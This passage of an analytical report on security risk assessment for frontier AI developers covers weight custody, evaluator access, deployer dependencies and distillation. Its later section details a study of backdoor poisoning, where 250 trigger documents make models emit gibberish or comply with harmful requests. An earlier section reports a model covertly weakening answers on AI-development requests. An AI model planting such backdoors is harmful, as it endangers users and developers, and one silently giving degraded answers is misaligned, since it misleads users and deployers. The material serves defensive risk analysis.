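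RAND's experts had argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate use. Each view is reasonable for some kinds of use. Capacity for five hundred readers may be enough for a research department, but a public service with a million simultaneous readers would need 2,000 times as much. A thief who could use all that capacity would finish in a little over two hours. The developer could divide the service among 2,000 enclaves, but it would then have 2,000 copies to guard.

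The design therefore best suits the first row of the custodian table. Customers can't reach a model on an isolated network over the internet, and RAND had already called for more research on how to serve a model at SL5. Private installations would have to meet the same building and staffing requirements, which few customers could afford.

Thiergart and colleagues leave measures specific to misaligned AI models to later versions. They are also unsure whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, and whether encryption can adequately protect long-distance links between enclaves. If it can't, large transfers would have to travel on physical media, which could rule out training one model across several sites. It is also unclear whether certification means much when the company's own security officer grants it, as the draft allows. The work has since moved on to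 prototypes, and a staff profile from the research training programme MATS describes the team as building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier developers.

### What developers claim

Twelve developers had published safety frameworks by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). These frameworks describe how a company will protect its models, including through information security. A company's promise to reach a security level is weaker evidence than a statement that it has reached that level, and an outside test is stronger evidence than either.

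Anthropic made a more specific claim in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter standard called ASL-3. Its policy at the time required it to check that an ASL-3 model was "highly protected against non-state attackers" trying to steal the weights. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes the earlier ASL-2 security measures as defences against opportunistic theft. The company applied ASL-3 as a precaution, without having established that the model required it. In its report on the measures, Anthropic said that the initial implementation would almost certainly not be perfect.

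Anthropic's ASL-3 is not equivalent to RAND's SL3, despite the similar name. RAND includes insiders among the attackers that SL3 should stop, but Anthropic's policy excluded "sophisticated insiders", meaning those who had or could request access to systems that process the weights.

This exclusion led to a dispute about cloud providers. A LessWrong post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that employees of Amazon or Google were not "insiders" in any ordinary sense, so Anthropic had promised to protect the weights from them but probably couldn't. A commenter from Anthropic replied that a policy update of 14 May 2025 had put this threat out of scope. The commenter also doubted that such companies had executive-approved teams for stealing from partners.

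The reply may well be right that the threat is unlikely, since a cloud provider that stole from its customers would risk losing a large business. But a developer can keep an unlikely threat in the scope of its assessment and rate it V1, with a reason that others can check. If the policy had named cloud providers' staff, as the custodian table does, readers would not have had to argue about what "insider" means.

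### Letting outside testers in

Developers choose to make some outsiders custodians so that they can test the models. An evaluator who can only send queries can try only a limited number of inputs and may misjudge why the model responded as it did. Access to the model's internals allows a more rigorous test, but a thief could then steal more from the evaluator. To help developers and evaluators negotiate access, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) maps kinds of access against kinds of risk. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert work with RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, and consulted 39 experts. Google supported the project and, as a developer, has an interest in how much access outsiders get.

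The framework uses three access levels. At AL1 ("black box"), the evaluator can send queries and see the outputs, and has only basic documentation. AL2 ("grey box") adds partial access to the internals, such as the probability of each word or the ability to train the model further. AL3 ("white box") gives full access, including to the weights, training data and internal test results.

The full matrix has eight types of access and eight columns, for seven security risks and one outcome, the use of the model to cause harm. The ratings most relevant to custody are these, with a dash where the matrix gives none:

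| Type of access | Level | Model theft | Tampering with the model | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Access that outlasts the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | AL1–2 | Medium | – | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading the internals | AL2–3 | High | – | High | Medium | – |
| Changing the internals | AL2–3 | Medium | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Training data | AL2–3 | – | Medium | High | Medium | – |
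| Computing infrastructure | AL2–3 | Medium | Medium | Medium | High | High |

Even simple queries get a medium rating for theft, because a rival can train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have distilled OpenAI's models. Guarding copies of the weights doesn't prevent distillation, so the team has to assess it separately.

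"High" means the access is a primary mechanism for the threat, and "medium" means it makes the threat meaningfully worse. These ratings are more useful in EBIOS workshop 3, for deciding which attack paths through an evaluator deserve a scenario, than in an EBIOS grid. A team can't transfer them to the grid because they don't measure likelihood or severity.

Some of the entries are doubtful. The entry for reading the internals has no rating for access that outlasts the test, although Hurel and colleagues write that lingering access amplifies threats at every level. An evaluator whose permission to read the weights never expires is an obvious danger. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and want them refined with evidence from real evaluations.

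In the best-known case, Meta gave its language model LLaMA to vetted outside researchers in February 2023, and the complete model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues classify this as accidental exposure and blame human and technical errors along with inadequate protection. Vetting the recipients did not let Meta control what happened to the files afterwards.

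Giving evaluators deeper access doesn't have to create another copy of the weights. If they study the weights on the developer's machines, the developer remains the only custodian, but it may be able to see the test questions, which makes the test less independent. Hurel and colleagues propose controls that include environments from which nobody can export data, credentials that expire automatically and a contractual duty to destroy data. Under the framework, the developer is responsible for all the technical controls, and the developer and the evaluators share responsibility for nearly all the procedural and contractual ones.

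Hurel and colleagues cover only closed models and exclude access by regulators and law enforcement, so a team has to assess government custodians without guidance from that work. A government can be both a custodian and a risk source, because the agency that tests a model may belong to the same state as an intelligence service that wants it. RAND adds that a company's weights are much harder to protect if its own country's intelligence services have a history of operating against domestic targets.

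### When anyone can download the weights

RAND leaves published models out of its scheme because securing particular copies no longer has any value. Once a developer releases the weights openly, the feared event "an outsider holds a complete copy" is certain at any security level. The team only has severity left to assess, and it has to do so before the release, while the developer can still decide against publishing.

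The assessment should include what other people could turn the model into. WormGPT, a 2023 tool for writing phishing messages and malware, was based on the open model GPT-J 6B, which its creator claimed to have trained further on data about malware. The developer of an open model can't respond to such misuse by closing the user's account. It can publish a safer version, but people can keep using the old one.

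Sharing weights with many selected recipients can be almost as risky as releasing them openly. If a developer gives copies to 200 research groups, and each independently has a 1% chance of leaking the weights in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 87%. A developer considering such a programme should assess the risk as if it were publishing the weights. If it is unsure how severe the harm could be, it can first offer the model through an interface it controls and watch for misuse, because it can withdraw that access later.

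## What risks pass between a developer and its deployers?

Most deployers don't have the model's weights. They send requests to a model on the developer's or a cloud provider's machines and use the answers in their own products or work. The developer can therefore change the model or cut off access, within the limits of the contract. The deployer decides what to connect the model to and who may use it, so each side is a stakeholder in the other's risk assessment.

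### One model behind many products

*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of frontier AI in critical infrastructure, warns of "common-mode" risk, in which a single compromised model or component affects many otherwise independent organisations.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 500 hospitals each use a different model, and that each model has an independent 1% chance of a serious failure in a given year. On average, five hospitals a year will have a failure, and the chance of 20 or more is below one in a million. If all 500 use the same model, the average is still five, but there is a 1% chance that every hospital fails at once. A hospital assessing only its own risk would estimate 1% in both cases. The developer knows how many customers share the model, so it can better assess the risk of a joint failure.

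A deployer's backup can also depend on the same developer as its main system. A hospital might buy assistants from two companies so that one can replace the other, without knowing that both run on the same model. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, call this shared reliance "homogenization". They add that switching to another model can require retraining, new tests and changes to the product, so even a deployer that knows about the problem may put up with it.

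### Changes in behaviour

A deployer tests a model before using it, but the developer can later change how the model behaves. The developer may also limit the model in ways the deployer's tests don't detect.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a 319-page system card, a document about the model's safety. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that one paragraph of the card disclosed a hidden restriction. When the model detected a request about advanced AI development, such as building infrastructure to train large models, it would give a weaker answer without telling the user. After researchers and developers protested, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the restriction visible.

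Deployers can plan for a visible refusal, for example by having their software pass the request to another model or a person, but they can't do this when a deliberately weakened answer looks normal. Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic across all customers, but the share could have been far higher for a company that builds training infrastructure.

### Three cases of lost access

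Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21pm Eastern time and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Willison (2026), a software developer, ran a script that queried Fable 5 about once a minute, and he lost access at 9:59pm, less than five hours after the order. He received an error message with an instruction to use an older model, Opus 4.8.

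The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic's own account, argues that the technique exposed no abilities unique to the model, because less capable models could find the same software vulnerabilities. It also says the government's letter gave no details of the concern. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Access returned on Anthropic's own services the next day and was due to return on the cloud platforms later.

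The Fable 5 outage lasted more than 18 days, but it would not count as the feared event "all users lose access for more than a day" because Anthropic's other models kept working. A deployer whose product depended on Fable 5 would still have considered it a feared event. Developers and deployers should therefore rate the loss of each important model as well as the loss of the whole service.

The case also fits EBIOS poorly because nobody attacked the service. The feared event covers any cause, but a team looking for attackers in workshop 2 would probably not list a government using its legal powers. The team can still add the risk directly to the final grid. A second American developer might not be a reliable backup. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

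Fable 5 returned with a new classifier, an automated filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the filter would also flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The model's name had not changed, so a deployer that checked only whether the service was running again would have missed the change.

OpenAI gave much more warning to Cursor, a coding tool. SpaceX, which also owns an AI developer, completed its purchase of Cursor's parent company on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to end Cursor's access, and proposed 12 November as the date. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. The notice period was 76 days, the maximum under the contract. Shah and Kalia report for Reuters that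 OpenAI had only a limited time to cancel after the change of ownership.

Cursor's chief executive said his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure", but that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of its users' traffic. International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* also mentions that users could still reach the models by other routes, such as their own OpenAI accounts or a cloud platform. The severity for Cursor was therefore probably modest, and much lower than for a product built on a single model. The trigger was a sale, which a security team watching for attacks and outages could easily overlook. A deployer should read the change-of-ownership clauses in its model contracts before it agrees to a takeover.

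Customers can also cause a loss of access. In February 2026 the US defence department designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to supply a version of its model without guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The designation barred the department and its partners from using Anthropic's products. A defence contractor could therefore lose access because of a dispute in which it had no part, and uptime measurements would not show the loss because the service was running normally. Anthropic lost business because it kept limits on how customers could use its model.

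### How a deployer can harm the developer

A deployer may connect the model to systems that the developer never considered. Thapa and colleagues describe an electricity grid operator whose AI assistant reads engineering manuals, incident tickets and vendor advisories. An attacker tampers with one of these sources, the assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action, and a tired operator accepts it. The developer's model may have worked as it did in testing, but the resulting accident could still damage the developer's reputation and lead to claims against it.

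Thapa and colleagues recommend "bounded deployment", which means giving the system narrow permissions, isolating it, keeping a way to undo its actions and requiring human approval for important steps. These limits also help if a model acts outside its task.

A deployer can weaken safeguards by training the model further or removing a filter. It can also leak its access key, whose usefulness to a thief depends on what it unlocks. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected partners for defensive security work. A stolen Mythos 5 key would be much more useful than a Fable 5 key to someone planning a cyberattack.

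The EBIOS threat level can underrate a deployer with reduced safeguards, because dependency measures how much the developer needs the deployer. A small security firm with access to a model like Mythos 5 might score 1 for dependency, 3 for penetration, 2 for maturity and 3 for trust. Its threat level would be (1 × 3) / (2 × 3) = 0.5, which is in the watch zone under the vaccine firm's thresholds. The team should write a scenario for every such deployer, whatever its score.

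Misuse by a deployer's own customers is harder to detect. If a deployer sends all its users' requests through one account, the developer may not be able to tell whether a suspicious series of requests came from one person or fifty. Developers can keep records for longer. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 to study attempts to bypass the safeguards, but a deployer that handles medical or legal documents then has to assess what would happen if someone stole those records from Anthropic.

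### ANSSI's crisis exercise

On 11 February 2025, during the AI Action Summit in Paris, ANSSI ran a tabletop exercise on attacks through the AI supply chain. According to ANSSI's *AI & Cyber* (2025), the exercise involved more than 200 professionals of 20 nationalities, including staff from some 70 companies, with 50 facilitators and observers. ANSSI mixed AI specialists, security specialists and crisis managers in each room and revealed the events step by step.

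In the first scenario, opportunistic attackers exploited a critical vulnerability in an open-source model for office tasks, and data leaked through an office assistant. In the second, a state attacker poisoned video surveillance data at an airport to compromise a critical AI control system.

Participants identified the division of responsibility between providers and customers as one of eight main issues. They thought it needed particular attention when something goes wrong, because different parties may control the models, data and automated decisions that make up an AI system. They recommended that providers build in the security needed to protect customers, and that customers take reasonable care to understand and check what they use.

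ANSSI's *Synthèse des échanges des participants autour des questions directrices*, a summary of participants' comments, notes that correcting a model can disrupt the further training that customers have done on the old version. Fixing a vulnerability could therefore break a customer's product. Participants suggested strengthening the guardrails around the model, temporarily replacing the model, or sending customers small adjustments to the weights with instructions. Anthropic took the first approach with its new classifier for Fable 5, which also had a drawback for customers.

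Participants also found it hard to tell attacks from malfunctions. In the airport scenario, the operator might have the camera footage while the supplier understands the model, so neither could determine the cause alone.

The exercise gathered opinions from experienced people but did not measure how well their organisations would respond. The summary is also inconsistent in places. Its discussion of crisis plans first calls for a significant overhaul but ends by saying no complete rethink is necessary. The summary calls EBIOS Risk Manager perfectly suited to AI systems, but ANSSI publishes the method, and the exercise did not test it.

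### Who has which duties under the EU AI Act?

Under the EU's AI Act, a "provider" develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A "deployer" uses a system in its professional activities. A company that sells a product built on someone else's model is therefore normally a provider, and a hospital that buys the product is a deployer.

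Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to give companies that want to build on them documentation explaining what the models can and can't do. Most of the other duties relevant to deployers concern "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment. The provider of such a system must manage its risks, test it, write instructions for it and design it so that people can oversee it. Under Article 26, the deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If the deployer suspects a serious risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

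Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider must then supply the necessary information and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A hospital that turns a general chatbot into a tool for deciding who gets emergency care first could therefore take on a provider's duties without help from the original company.

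These rules settle some of the questions from ANSSI's exercise, such as who must report a serious incident. They don't require a developer to keep a model available. A provider may even have to withdraw or disable its high-risk system if it finds that the system breaks the rules.

### Who can repair a harm?

The party legally responsible for a harm may not be the one able to repair it in practice. Hopkins and colleagues distinguish four responses to harm: recourse stops it, repair corrects it, reparation compensates for it, and prevention reduces it before it occurs.

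If an update to the model makes the hospital's assistant recommend doses that are too high, the hospital can stop the harm by switching the assistant off, but only the developer can correct the model. The developer doesn't know which patients received the wrong dose. To find and treat them, the hospital must have kept its own records of the assistant's answers, and it needs the developer to tell it exactly when the update happened.

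Compensation depends partly on bargaining power. Hopkins and colleagues warn that model providers can impose non-negotiable terms that disclaim responsibility, leaving downstream companies to absorb the costs. If a patient is injured, the developer can blame the deployer's integration while the deployer blames the model, and the patient may be sent from one support desk to another. They also use thought experiments to compare a healthcare supply chain under three simplified market structures, illustrating how a party's position affects its chance of redress. The comparison doesn't show how often injured people get help in practice.

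### What each side needs to tell the other

Each side needs facts that only the other has. The table lists the most important ones.

| From | Information | Use in the other side's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Changes to the model, filters or standing instructions, including limits that weaken answers | Deciding when to repeat tests |
| Developer | Notice period and all grounds for ending access | Rating the loss of the model |
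| Developer | Known flaws and temporary protections | Rating likelihood and choosing measures |
| Deployer | What it uses the model for, and who is harmed if an answer is wrong or missing | Rating severity for society |
| Deployer | Systems and data that the model can reach, and any changes to safeguards | Writing operational scenarios |
| Deployer | Who its users are and how it checks them | Rating misuse, and limiting a suspension to the users it concerns |
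| Deployer | Incidents, lost keys and changes of ownership | Updating the study |

The Fable 5 suspension shows why information about users matters. If deployers had been able to prove their users' nationality, Anthropic might have kept the model running for some of them. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to verify nationality. But collecting nationality means holding more personal data, and deployers may be reluctant to share user details with a developer that sells competing products.

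Developers have reason to withhold some details of a flaw, because a full description could help attackers. They can first tell deployers which uses are affected and how to protect those uses, then release the technical details once the flaw is fixed. Participants in ANSSI's exercise wanted secure channels for these disclosures, and warnings that data scientists without security training could understand.

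A small deployer may be unable to get any of these commitments. It should then assume that access could end without notice and prepare another way to do the work. For critical processes, participants in ANSSI's exercise recommended a manual procedure, which would still work if every available model failed at once.

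## What changes when the asset is a learned system?

Security agencies devised their assessment methods for systems that people design, with parts that engineers can inspect and replace. A learned system gets its behaviour from training on data, so some conventional assessment practices stop working. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research arguing that traditional software risk management doesn't adequately address the unpredictability and opacity of AI. Thapa and colleagues argue similarly about critical infrastructure, where operators have long relied on bounded behaviour, transparent components and decisions at human speed. Both are reviews, and neither examines a frontier developer.

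Five assumptions matter most to such a company: that it can contain a loss, that it can check the integrity of what it protects, that customers can't copy the asset by using it, that business values and supporting assets are distinct, and that little changes between reviews.

### A stolen copy keeps working

After most security incidents, a company can limit its loss by changing a stolen password, canceling a leaked key or remotely wiping a lost laptop. A developer can do nothing equivalent for stolen weights, and if it later corrects a dangerous flaw in the model, the correction won't reach the thief's copy.

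Conventional methods cover secrets that nobody can take back. The vaccine firm's competitor would keep the research it stole, but it would still need trials and a factory before it could sell a vaccine. Someone who steals a finished model needs only suitable hardware to run it, and can pass copies to people with worse intentions.

An EBIOS team records the severity and likelihood of each residual risk before and after treatment. For stolen weights, the two severity ratings should usually be the same. The developer can do very little after the theft to reduce the harm, so a good incident-response plan doesn't justify lowering the severity rating after treatment.

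It also affects the treatment plan, which ANSSI's example divides into governance, protection, defence and resilience. The example's resilience measure, a continuity plan, helps with an outage but restores nothing after a theft, since the developer still has its own copy. The money should go mainly to protection and to catching a theft in progress.

An assessment team can estimate whether a thief could copy all of a model's weights before staff stop the transfer. In an invented example, staff need an hour to notice an unusual transfer and cut the connection. Copying 2 terabytes of weights at 10 gigabits per second would take about 27 minutes, so staff would be too late to prevent a complete theft. At 1 gigabit per second, copying would take nearly four and a half hours, so they could stop it before it finished. Thapa and colleagues include the time from detection to containment among their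 five criteria for judging AI security in critical infrastructure. For each copy of the weights, a developer could record how long a full transfer would take and how long staff would need to notice and stop it.

### An unaltered file can contain a bad model

A matching hash is no evidence that a model behaves well, because an attacker may have tampered with the training data before the model file existed.

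*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., October 2025) examined how much training data an attacker has to control. It was the largest experiment on this kind of attack at the time, by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needs a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which implied that larger models were harder to poison because they train on more text.

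The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the learned numbers). They trained every size on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, and the two smaller sizes also on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data and trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

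Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. The researchers chose this crude behaviour because they could measure it without further training. They used perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

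The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, with the trigger raising perplexity by more than 200 at the end of training. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet attacking them took no more poisoned documents. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training data. Controlling 0.1% of it would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

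Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with other behaviours. They trained an existing model, Pythia, to switch from English to German after a trigger. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. For Llama, increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. This matters to any developer that buys examples from contractors, because one dishonest employee could write the poisoned ones.

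Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted early in training survives realistic safety training, and they call previous findings on this inconclusive. One earlier team found that gibberish backdoors survived, but only tested models of at most 7 billion parameters. Another found that backdoors persist more often in large models, but did not plant them during the first phase of training. In the German test, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. More complex behaviours may also need more examples. The largest models in the experiment were also small, using by a common rule of thumb about 1/5,000 of the computation of a training run of 10^26 operations. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an attacker may need very little data, but weak evidence about how much damage a poisoned frontier model would do.

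Getting a few hundred documents into a training set is probably not the hard part of poisoning a model. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which equals about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used training set. That is about 1,700 times the share that was enough to poison the 13-billion-parameter models.

Finding the poisoned documents afterwards is much harder. If every document were as long as these, the largest models' training set would contain about 155 million. Reviewers who read 100,000 of them at random would have a 15% chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned ones. An automatic filter could easily remove pages of gibberish, but it might miss poison that reads well. Researchers have also made a model learn a response to a particular prompt when neither the prompt nor the response appeared in its training data.

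Testers of the finished model have to find the exact trigger. In the German and harmful-request experiments, the models mostly behaved normally when given a phrase that merely resembled it. If a trigger consists of three words from a list of 10,000, there are a trillion possibilities, and a tester who tried 1,000 a second would need more than 30 years to go through them all. Participants in ANSSI's crisis exercise saw a similar difficulty with known flaws. It is hard to warn customers or correct the model if nobody can identify exactly which input sets off the flaw.

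Backups offer little help either. If 250 poisoned documents were scattered at random through a training run, the first would appear on average after about 0.4% of the run, so almost every checkpoint would already have been trained on at least one of them.

A team can still account for poisoning. When it rates likelihood in workshop 4, it should ask whether the attacker could insert a few hundred poisoned documents into the training data, rather than what share of the data he controls. Inserting the data then scores high on feasibility for a state or a contractor's employee. The later steps are more likely to stop the attack, because the backdoor has to survive further training and go undetected in testing.

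The developer should keep its training data in searchable form, so that when someone exposes a poisoned website, it can find out which models were trained on it. It can also plant a known backdoor in a trial model and see whether its testers find it. If they usually fail, a clean result on a real model is only weak evidence that the model has no backdoor. Participants in ANSSI's exercise recommended watching a deployed model for drifts in performance and unexpected biases, which may be signs of tampering. Souly and colleagues point out that the defender has one advantage, because the attacker has to choose the poison first and the developer can inspect both the data and the model afterwards.

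### Customers can copy abilities through the interface

A bank's customers can use its website for years without obtaining the bank's software, but a model's customers can use its answers to train another model to imitate it, which is called distillation. Distillation differs from parameter extraction in ANSSI's classification of attacks because the new model has its own weights and copies only the original's capabilities.

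Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the most detailed figures. In February 2026 the company accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, in breach of its terms of service and regional restrictions.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | Abilities it allegedly tried to copy |
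|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, avoiding politically censored topics |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use, coding and data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, use of tools |

One technique was to give Claude a finished answer and ask it to write out the reasoning that might have led to it, which produced worked examples for training. Many of the prompts would have looked harmless individually. Accounts averaged about 700 exchanges each, so a per-account usage limit might have missed much of the traffic. The laboratories reached Claude through commercial resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the traffic with other customers' requests. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that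 model within 24 hours.

These are one company's allegations against its competitors. Anthropic attributes the campaigns to the laboratories with "high confidence", citing network addresses, request metadata and reports from industry partners, but its announcement describes this evidence only in general terms. It also uses the case to argue for export controls on chips, a policy it already supported. The figures measure how much the laboratories allegedly collected, but not how much this improved their models.

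A developer can include distillation in its study by adding the model's outputs as an eighth business value, as the SL5 draft's list of assets suggests. The feared event would be a rival training a comparable model on those outputs. A reasonable severity would be 3 for the company and 4 for society, the same as for a leak of know-how, because the rival still has to pay for training and usually gets a weaker model. A lower rating for society would be hard to justify because the imitation probably lacks the original's safeguards.

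In workshop 3, the team should score the channel instead of the individual customer. One account has little influence over any business value, but a reseller with 20,000 accounts could score 3 for penetration under the broader definition used for suppliers. Cloud platforms that offer the model belong in the same scenario because the fraudulent accounts were spread across them too.

Anthropic says it therefore looks for coordinated behaviour across accounts, shares indicators with other developers and cloud providers, and has tightened checks on education, research and start-up accounts, which the fraudsters had used most. It is also working on ways to make answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers. These measures cannot eliminate the risk while the model is on sale, because the answers are what customers pay for.

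### The weights are both a value and a support

The EBIOS distinction between business values and supporting assets is clear for a vaccine formula and the server that stores it.

Model weights are both a business value and a supporting asset, because they are information worth stealing and they also produce every answer the service gives. The seven business values proposed earlier for a developer include the weights, but the only supporting assets listed for intended behaviour are the written specification, the system prompt and the filters. A team that followed the list literally might never consider an insider who secretly retrains the model in service. If the team instead listed the weights only as a supporting asset, their theft would have no feared event and therefore no severity rating.

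The simplest fix is to list the weights twice, keeping them as a business value and adding them as a supporting asset for intended behaviour and service to users. If the developer trains on conversations, the weights also support user data, since a model may reproduce personal details from its training. The 2024 edition of EBIOS allows this, as ANSSI suggests that information used by several processes can be treated as a business value in its own right.

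The double entry also shows a conflict between protective measures. Engineers keep spare copies of a supporting asset to protect it against fire or failure, but each spare copy of the weights is another target for a thief. In the illustrative ratings, an outage of more than a day scored 2 for society and a leak of the weights scored 5. A developer that accepts those ratings should keep fewer spare copies than its engineers would like, even if this makes a long outage slightly more likely.

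### When should the developer reassess?

ANSSI recommends a steering committee in addition to the customary three-year and one-year cycles. The committee would meet every six months while the organisation is building up its security and every twelve months after that.

Frontier models change much faster. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and by June 2026 it had also released Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A study done when Opus 4 came out would not be due for a full repeat until May 2028. Even a yearly review could have missed that Fable 5 went on sale, went off sale and came back with a new filter within 22 days.

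The fault lies more with the customary intervals than with the method, which already allows shorter cycles and updates between them. But ANSSI leaves the organisation to decide which events call for an update. For a frontier developer, these would be a sensible start:

| Event | What the team should review |
|---|---|
| The developer fixes the data for a large training run | Poisoning scenarios, scores of data contractors |
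| A model crosses a capability threshold | Severity of theft and misuse, protection of every copy |
| A new party receives a copy of the weights | List of custodians, attack paths through the new one |
| The developer retrains a model in service or changes its system prompt or filters | Behaviour tests, scenarios for intended behaviour |
| A model gets a new tool or wider access to data | Operational scenarios that involve that model |
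| Someone finds a poisoned source or a backdoor | Every model that trained on the same source |
| The developer detects a distillation campaign | Recent activity of competitors, scores of resellers |
| A supplier or custodian reports a breach | Its maturity score, and scenarios that pass through it |
| Anyone can download a model of equal capability | Severity of theft for the older model, which may fall |
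| New research changes what an attacker needs | Likelihood of the scenarios concerned |

The last event is easy to overlook because nothing changes inside the company. Suppose a team rated poisoning as rather unlikely in 2024 because an attacker would need 0.1% of the training data. That reason no longer held once the 250-document result appeared a year later, even if the developer's data, suppliers and models had not changed.

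The team can't repeat all five workshops each time, because twelve full repeats a year would mean 36 to 90 days of meetings. ANSSI asks only for an update at the appropriate level, which could be an afternoon on one or two rows of the study. Someone should be responsible for noticing each event. If the developer controls the event, as it does with a release, the review should happen beforehand, while the developer can still delay the event.

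### Where ordinary security is enough

Most of the attacks on AI companies and their suppliers described so far had little to do with machine learning. An attacker got into Mixpanel with a text message, the breach at Mercor began with a tampered software library, and METR lost a key. Even the alleged distillation campaigns depended on fake accounts and resellers, which any online business might face. ANSSI and its co-signatories likewise start their joint risk analysis from the premise that AI systems are software, so developers should first apply existing good practice to them, including in incident and vulnerability management.

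This is a strong argument for spending on basic security first, but a weaker argument that poisoning is rare, because companies are more likely to notice ordinary attacks. Charges from a stolen key may show up on a bill, whereas a backdoor can have no visible effect until someone uses the trigger. Nobody knows how many poisoned models have passed companies' tests.

Much of the conventional method needs no change. The team should still begin with the company's missions, map its suppliers and compare its practices with the security baseline. If administrators share accounts or old servers lack updates, ANSSI's advice to fix such gaps before studying sophisticated attacks still applies to an AI developer. The treatment plan needs owners and deadlines, and someone with authority has to accept the residual risks.

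The first response to an incident can also stay much the same. Participants in ANSSI's exercise would disconnect a compromised AI system from the internet but leave the machine switched on to preserve evidence, as they might with any server. They expected the investigation to be harder, because traditional methods may not work on an opaque model. They suggested analysing records of the model's operation, inputs and outputs. A developer must decide to keep such records before an incident, and the records are sensitive if they contain users' conversations.

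### Grall's toolbox

Grall's *Methodological tools for artificial intelligence (AI)* also adapts existing methods. It is an open collection of documents for organisations that need to manage AI-related risks. In June 2026 it contained a risk management method, a case study, a catalogue of best practices, a list of AI uses and functions, and a guide to reference documents such as standards. The documents are meant to fit into an organisation's existing procedures, especially the certification of systems, so a company that uses EBIOS could add the AI material without starting again.

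Grall publishes a list of planned improvements and an assessment of each document, based on the project's own judgement rather than a trial. He calls the method's added value "huge" but warns that the method may appear to focus only on EBIOS. The best practices cover a very wide field, and he notes that it has no worldwide consensus on the criteria for trust.

The collection is still changing. Between September 2025 and June 2026, Grall added a case study and removed a separate document on trust criteria. He also added a new essential task, which is to demonstrate that the method complies with the EU's AI Act. He moved another task, describing the method in the terms of ISO 31000 or ISO/IEC 27005, from those he should do to those he could do. That description would help companies that don't use EBIOS.

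Another planned addition is a way to characterise how an AI system is used, so that a team can select the relevant reference documents. Participants in ANSSI's exercise likewise concluded that each use needs its own risk analysis. This is practical for a hospital that wants a chatbot for one task, but a frontier developer sells the same model for thousands of tasks and can't analyse each one. It would have to group them by the harm that a wrong or malicious answer could cause.

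## Can the model itself be a source of risk?

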